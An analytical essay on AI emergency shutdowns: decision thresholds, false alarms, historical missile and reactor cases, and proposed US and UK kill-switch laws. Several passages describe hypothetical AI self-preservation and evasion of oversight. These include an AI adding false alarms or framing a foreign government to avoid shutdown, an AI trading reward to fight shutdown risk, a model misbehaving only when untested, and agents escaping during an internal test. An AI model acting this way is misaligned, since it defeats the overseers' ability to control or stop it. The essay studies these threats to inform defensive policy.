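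The AI can also provoke false alarms. Suppose one alarm in four is real, which is just enough to justify a worldwide power shutdown. If the AI adds nine more false alarms for every real one, only one in thirteen is real, or about 8%. Officials who then ignore the alarm are applying the rule correctly, so the AI avoids a shutdown without tampering with the switch. Their best response is probably to find out who is causing the alarms, since a sudden rise is itself suspicious.

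A forger who can push the apparent probability above the threshold can use the alarm to make the defenders harm themselves. In the example, a successful forgery kills 500 million people. Tom's Hardware describes a smaller version of this danger, where a criminal takes over a remote kill switch for AI chips and disables legitimate users' hardware. A trigger that goes off easily therefore gives attackers a new way to do harm, and its designers should count the chance of manipulation among its risks.

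Even good evidence of an attack may not identify the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that began with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The p in the formula therefore has to be the probability of an attack that the measure would stop. Officials might be 90% sure that someone was attacking but only 20% sure that it was an AI, which is too low to justify the power shutdown. An AI that framed a foreign government could keep that second estimate low, or start a war.

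Acting too readily might also give an AI a reason to resist. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can either tolerate a risk of shutdown at every step or give up some reward once to fight and remove that risk. If a patient AI values the next step's reward at 99% of the current one's and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, it will give up as much as about 49 steps' worth of reward to fight. At a risk of 0.1%, it will give up only about 8. The model exaggerates the AI's incentive by assuming that fighting always works, but it suggests that frequent false alarms could make a real confrontation more likely.

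### Disagreement about the numbers

One objection is that people disagree about the probability. Superforecasters and AI risk experts differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction by 2100. Doctors have a related problem, though their subject is much better understood. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to set a treatment threshold, despite several attempts to measure one.

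Disagreement about the starting probability matters less as evidence comes in. In the example of daily checks, just one or two more suspicious results would offset an eightfold difference. Disagreement about how well a shutdown would work is harder to resolve, because investigating the attack may reveal little about it.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) favors tripwires, which are commitments to take a given step if tests show a given danger, because they rely less on forecasts. It notes that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out risks it assesses as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Even the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is above that cutoff, at about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Tripwires make it easier to act without settling disputes about likelihood. But someone has to decide where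 to set each one, which implies a view about how much evidence is enough.

Another dispute is about L. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive leaves out everyone who would have lived later. If future generations raised L a thousandfold, the threshold for the more effective power shutdown would fall from 25% to 0.025%, and a large enough L would seem to justify almost anything. That overlooks the danger that the shutdown itself could destroy the future. If it has a probability d of causing a collapse from which humanity never recovers, its cost becomes C + dL and the threshold becomes

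(C + dL) / (eL) = C/(eL) + d/e

As L grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second stays the same. If d is 1%, the threshold never falls below 4% when e is 0.25, or below 20% when e is 0.05. Even a 20% minimum is a large change from the earlier conclusion that nothing could justify the less effective shutdown. People who value future lives differently could therefore agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about cutting the power.

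Large losses also give tiny probabilities great weight. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by threatening a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. The regional computing shutdown is a milder case. A government that always acted at its threshold of 1 in 8,000 would order about 8,000 shutdowns for each real attack. Together, the shutdowns would kill 80 million people, as many as they would save in the one real attack. The public would stop cooperating long before the 8,000th shutdown. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 8,000 chance from a 1 in 80,000 chance either, so a sensible government would want its estimate to be well above the threshold before acting.

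### Automatic triggers and reversible steps

Gruetzemacher would reserve automatic triggers mainly for small, easily reversed actions. He wants extremely reliable verification and a decision at the highest political level before a widespread shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, though he concedes that verification may be slow.

The arithmetic supports him. If people reviewed each alarm and wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a hundred, the 31% chance of a mistaken shutdown over ten years would fall to about 0.4%. But the review would take time, and a good forgery might fool both the system and the reviewers.

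Rosenfeld (2026) takes the opposite view in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, proposing simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, that would automatically cut power to the internet in an emergency. An intruder could not hack such a breaker remotely, but whatever detects the emergency could still be wrong.

Under Gruetzemacher's escalation rule, an incident justifies a measure once its damage is about as large as the damage the measure would do. This seems too permissive for a measure that only partly works. With e = 0.25, even an attack that is certain to happen would justify a shutdown only if it would do at least four times as much damage as the shutdown. Damage already done should count only as evidence of what is coming, since no shutdown can undo it.

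Milder measures also raise the bar for drastic ones. Suppose cutting some networks would cost a million lives and avert 20% of the loss, while the power shutdown would cost 500 million and avert 25%. Choosing the power shutdown instead costs another 499 million lives and saves at most another

(0.25 − 0.20) × 8 billion = 400 million

so it is never the better choice, although on its own it passed the test at 25%. A measure has to be better than the next mildest one, and not just better than doing nothing.

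OpenAI's new procedure requires little certainty before pausing an AI. Axios reports that when the company's monitoring raises an alarm, staff have to pause the AI's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping by default makes sense when a mistake wastes a few hours of computing, but it would be reckless for a power grid.

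Governments have fewer intermediate steps. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department export control order led to two Anthropic models going offline. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complained that there were no defined thresholds and nothing between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". His *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House the next month, describes a range of steps, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to shutting it off. It would have regulators consider requiring developers to be able to take these steps when there is evidence of a "credible risk". The government could order such steps only after finding that an incident had already occurred. But the incident could be fairly small, such as an AI interfering with an instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage.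 A company could ask the government to reconsider but would have to comply in the meantime, which is reasonable for a pause that officials can lift in a few days.

Small steps also provide information. If suspicious activity stops when one data center goes offline, investigators learn something about where the AI is running. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, suggests practicing with a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months. Such a drill would let officials measure the cost and speed of a shutdown instead of guessing, though it would reveal little about an AI that was hiding or resisting.

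A reversible step still requires a decision about when to reverse it, and wrongly restarting a dangerous AI may be much worse than waiting another day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through a similar decision, whether to release a model. In its example, a regulator starts out thinking that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe model would do something harmful in one test out of 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before release. If it would do so in one out of 10,000, the regulator needs more than 92,000. An AI could pass all of these tests if it misbehaved only when it thought nobody was testing it.

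## False alarms on record and who may order drastic action

No government has yet had to decide whether to switch off a country's computers or power to stop an AI. But people have made other drastic decisions on poor evidence, sometimes within minutes, and the records show what they relied on and what harm their mistakes caused.

### Missile warnings

Both nuclear superpowers have received convincing warnings of attacks that weren't happening.

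| Date and country | What the warning system showed | What had really happened | Time to reach a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979, United States | A massive Soviet missile attack | Data from a training exercise had got into the live system | About 6 minutes |
| September 26, 1983, Soviet Union | One American missile, then four more | Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches | About 5 minutes |
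| January 25, 1995, Russia | One missile, possibly from an American submarine | Norway had launched a rocket to study the northern lights | Within about 10 minutes |

During a false alarm in 1979, the United States launched fighter jets and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

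Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, couldn't check the satellite warning against ground radar, because the missiles would not have come within range for several more minutes. He later put the odds of a real attack at about even. He reported a malfunction because he distrusted the new satellite system and thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. His job was to report, not to launch. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, but they would have had less time and more reason to believe it.

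In 1995, after radar detected a rocket launched from Norway, Russian officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear strike. They stood down when radar showed the rocket flying away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to retaliating.

A second instrument that could check the first within minutes helped most. No similar check exists for an AI attack. Petrov's other argument, that a real attack would not look like the one reported, would help little against a superintelligence, because nobody knows what its attack would look like.

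It would also be a mistake to conclude that people reliably catch false alarms. Two US senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, reported in 1980 that the American system had produced 151 false alarms in 18 months, four of which raised the alert level of bombers and missiles. If each alarm had a 2% chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all of them would still be

0.98¹⁵¹ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. And if one of them had started a war, there might be nobody left to study the record.

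### A vaccine, grounded aircraft and reactors

In February 1976, a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey and may have infected about 230 others. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 45 million people were vaccinated between October and mid-December, when officials stopped the program because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases, and around 30 of these patients died.

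That doesn't prove the decision was wrong. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 116,000 Americans. Suppose the new strain would have killed as many, and that the vaccine would have halved the risk for the fifth of the population who received it. It would then have saved about 12,000 lives. Counting only deaths, the action threshold was

30 / 12,000 = 0.0025

so vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above 1 in 400.

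A better criticism is that officials treated making the vaccine and using it as one decision. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), the official review by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, discusses this problem. By October, eight months had passed without another outbreak, and the government could have stored the vaccine until one occurred. Waiting would have delayed protection if the virus had returned, since people need about two weeks to become immune, but it would have avoided all 450 cases.

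The grounding of American air traffic on September 11, 2001, was much faster. At about 9:45 a.m., after hijackers had flown three planes into buildings, managers at the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest suitable airport. They had never done this before. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and the sky was clear of them by about 12:15. Flights began to return two days later. Congress gave the airlines $5 billion for losses from both the grounding and the slump in travel over the following months, so the grounding itself cost them less.

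Hijackers already controlled a fourth plane, United 93, and the managers didn't know whether there were others. Landing every plane meant they didn't have to find out. United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania at about 10:03, and no hijackings beyond those four came to light, so the order to land may not have prevented any attacks. It was still reasonable, because the attack was known to be real and landing the planes was fairly safe. Pilots and controllers land planes every day and only had to do it all at once, whereas few people have ever practiced switching off a country's data centers.

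Nuclear reactors are the best example of frequent automatic shutdowns. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year's running. By the late 1990s the average was below one. Not all of these were false alarms, since many followed a real fault in a pump or a turbine, but hardly any prevented an accident that would have harmed the public. A reactor that stops for a day loses, at 1,000 megawatts and $50 a megawatt-hour,

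1,000 × 24 × 50 = $1.2 million

which is little compared with the cost of a meltdown.

Engineers also found a way to reduce false alarms without missing more real dangers. Many reactors have four separate sensors for each danger and shut down if any two detect it. Suppose each sensor independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real danger. Using four sensors instead of one cuts the chance of a false shutdown from 1% to about 0.06%. It also cuts the chance of missing a real danger from 1% to about 4 in a million, because at least three sensors would have to miss it. Both chances would be higher if one fault could affect several sensors at once.

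Mistakes did little harm when people could undo them quickly. A plane can take off again and a reactor can restart, but nobody can undo a vaccination or a missile launch. Reversing an action also takes preparation. In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii sent a false missile alert to phones across the islands. Officials learned of the mistake within minutes, but they had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one. Pausing an AI company's servers is like stopping a reactor. Cutting a country's power is more like the vaccination program, because some people would die before the power came back.

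### A simulated cabinet

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the closest thing to a rehearsal of such a decision about AI. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Fifty people took part across the four sessions, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

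The players first learned that somebody had attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attacks without anyone directing them. The agents had spread through computers around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

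The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore start a confrontation with the country whose help they needed most.

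Players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps extend the idea of a vector-agnostic defense, since the defender doesn't need to identify the method or the attacker.

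Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made players favor more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Petrov's uncertainty had the opposite effect, perhaps because nobody had yet died. The players also found that they lacked much of what they needed:

- a list of the most vulnerable systems, and a way to switch off those systems without switching off everything
- arrangements with the companies that make and run the machines, many of them abroad
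- experts who could quickly analyze an AI, work out where it came from and judge whether the attack was an accident
- estimates of how much harm their own emergency measures would do
- backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care

They also disagreed about the public's role. Some would have asked civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

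These results are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The designers chose a scenario about loss of control, and in the second half they told the players who was responsible, which a real government might never learn. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that point and so put most weight on preparing beforehand.

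RAND had made detailed recommendations for such preparation in July 2025. It found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also asked companies to write and practice escalation plans, and governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. These measures are mostly cheap and would also help with accidents, but they would not settle how much evidence justifies a drastic step.

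### Who could give the order

An export control order that relied on a law meant for something else took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The Commerce Department had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one model, Fable 5, so it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Nobody seems to have intended a worldwide shutdown. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

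Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the next month. A group of British MPs had already proposed a different kind of power in Alex Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The table compares the two proposals.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
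| Who gives the order | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A secretary of state |
| Who has to obey | Companies that offer the AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Data center operators |
| Which AI | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Any AI in a data center that serves many people in Britain, or essential services |
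| What must have happened | The AI interfered with a shutdown, hid from monitoring, pursued a goal nobody gave it, or caused 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | The minister has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI has contributed to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Checks on the order | A report to Congress, reconsideration by the department, and a federal appeals court | A report to Parliament within seven days and, if officials enforce the rules themselves, the High Court |
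| Enforcement | Fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | Criminal penalties, and officials could close premises or turn systems off |

Unlike the American bill, the British amendment lets a minister act on a reasonable belief, but only if the danger is catastrophic. Neither proposal sets an expiry date for orders.

The more important difference is who has to obey the order. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the government orders the company that provides the AI. That would work for a model on the company's own servers. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, however, a mid-sized firm ran its own version of a licensed model in rented space. The firm would probably earn too little for the act to cover it, and the developer had no control over that version. The British approach could cover this case because the order goes to whoever runs the building.

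The American bill also may not cover the incident its sponsors use to justify it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. A lawyer could argue that a test ends when the AI leaves the controlled environment, but the bill's text should settle this.

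The maximum fine of $20 million is severe for smaller companies but mild for the largest. It is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but about 15% of a day's revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company might prefer to pay while it contested the order. Hall reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026.

Other lawmakers have tried to act before models are released. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before deploying them. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it selected models by size and cost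 when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million cutoff in the AI Kill Switch Act.

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission a related power to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power can take a model off the European market, but it is not designed for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

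### Britain's refusal

The British amendment would require more preparation than the American bill. Data centers would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, set up secure channels for receiving one, and hold regular drills. They could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. These requirements would address several problems that RAND's players had, as well as the Hawaiian officials' lack of a plan for ending an emergency.

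In September 2026 the UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Lloyd 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed, saying that Britons would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences built in the United States (BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

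Both are right about an AI that has spread around the world. Suppose 5% of its copies were in Britain and they doubled every day. By the earlier formula, closing every British data center would set it back by

24 × log₂(1 / 0.95) ≈ 1.8 hours

But the amendment also covers a fault or attack that comes from a British data center. The argument fails in that case, because a government may still want to stop a dangerous AI in its own capital even if it can't stop every other one. Sobel told the House of Commons that London is Europe's largest data center market, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

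The government was still considering some new powers. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported the same month that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan also wanted better reporting of near misses. Serious incidents are rare, so near misses would give officials more cases to learn from.

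A week later the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refuse. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the amendment and that it could delay British access to the best models, which come from abroad. Even as she describes it, the amendment is mainly a power to investigate, so it would be more useful for preventing an emergency than for ending one.

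### For and against a central switch

The strongest reason to give a government this authority is speed. If ten cloud companies each had an independent 95% chance of acting in time on a voluntary request, the chance that all ten would do so is only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A legal duty with drills could raise each company's chance. It would also help with the problem Vermeer describes, in which a company that shuts down alone loses money to its competitors. A government can also collect and connect warnings from several companies, which none of them would do by itself.

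The main danger is abuse, since governments already shut down networks for their own purposes. Egypt cut off nearly all internet access for five days in 2011 during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many during conflicts or protests. A power to close data centers could take news sites offline as well as stop an AI, because the same buildings often host both. The British amendment defines AI broadly enough to include most software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the word "catastrophic" is almost its only protection against misuse. A court could overturn a bad order, but perhaps only after the election or protest was over.

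Making any order expire after a few days unless the legislature renews it would reduce this danger with little loss of safety. Officials facing a real attack should have more evidence by then. If the attack prevented the legislature from meeting, the order could stay in force until the legislature was able to meet.

An attacker might also seize the switch. In the same Commons debate, an MP probably overstated the evidence in warning that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Oslo's transport operator had found that the manufacturer could reach some buses' control systems over the mobile network, which could in theory let it stop them. But the wrong person could do as much damage with a connection meant for software updates as with a deliberate kill switch.

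This is a reason to centralize the authority to order a shutdown but not the mechanism for carrying it out. If a minister's order goes to staff at each data center, who check that it is real and then disconnect the equipment themselves, a hacker can't close every site by stealing one password. A button in the minister's office that cut the power directly would be faster and wouldn't depend on staff who might refuse, but it would be much more dangerous. Britain's proposed secure channels and drills would suit the arrangement that relies on staff.

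The case for central authority is therefore good for brief, limited orders to particular companies or data centers. It is weaker for a national power cut, because a mistaken or malicious order could kill people before anyone reversed it.

### Warning other countries

A government cannot order action in another country, so governments would have to ask each other for help. In all four of RAND's sessions, players wanted to cooperate with China against the AI, and they thought the two countries should set up a private channel for this before any crisis.

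Nuclear powers have had direct channels for urgent messages for decades. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorized launch that could risk nuclear war. Warnings can still fail, as in the 1995 rocket alert, when Norway had given notice of the launch but it had not reached the people watching the radar.

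A channel also needs someone willing to answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for about 12 hours. In 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. If an AI doubled its number of copies every day, that number would grow by about 40% in 12 hours, so a similar silence would be harmful but would not necessarily decide the outcome.

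Governments may hesitate to admit that something of theirs has escaped. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors. There is no equally binding rule for reporting AI incidents. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for such reports, but it is voluntary and designed for comparing cases afterwards.

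An AI incident would also be harder to confirm than Chernobyl, which any country with a radiation detector could check. A government warned about an escaped AI would need technical details, such as the internet addresses it was using, to find copies on its own territory. The government would also have to know that the warning was real, because an AI that could forge one might trick a rival country into shutting down its own networks.
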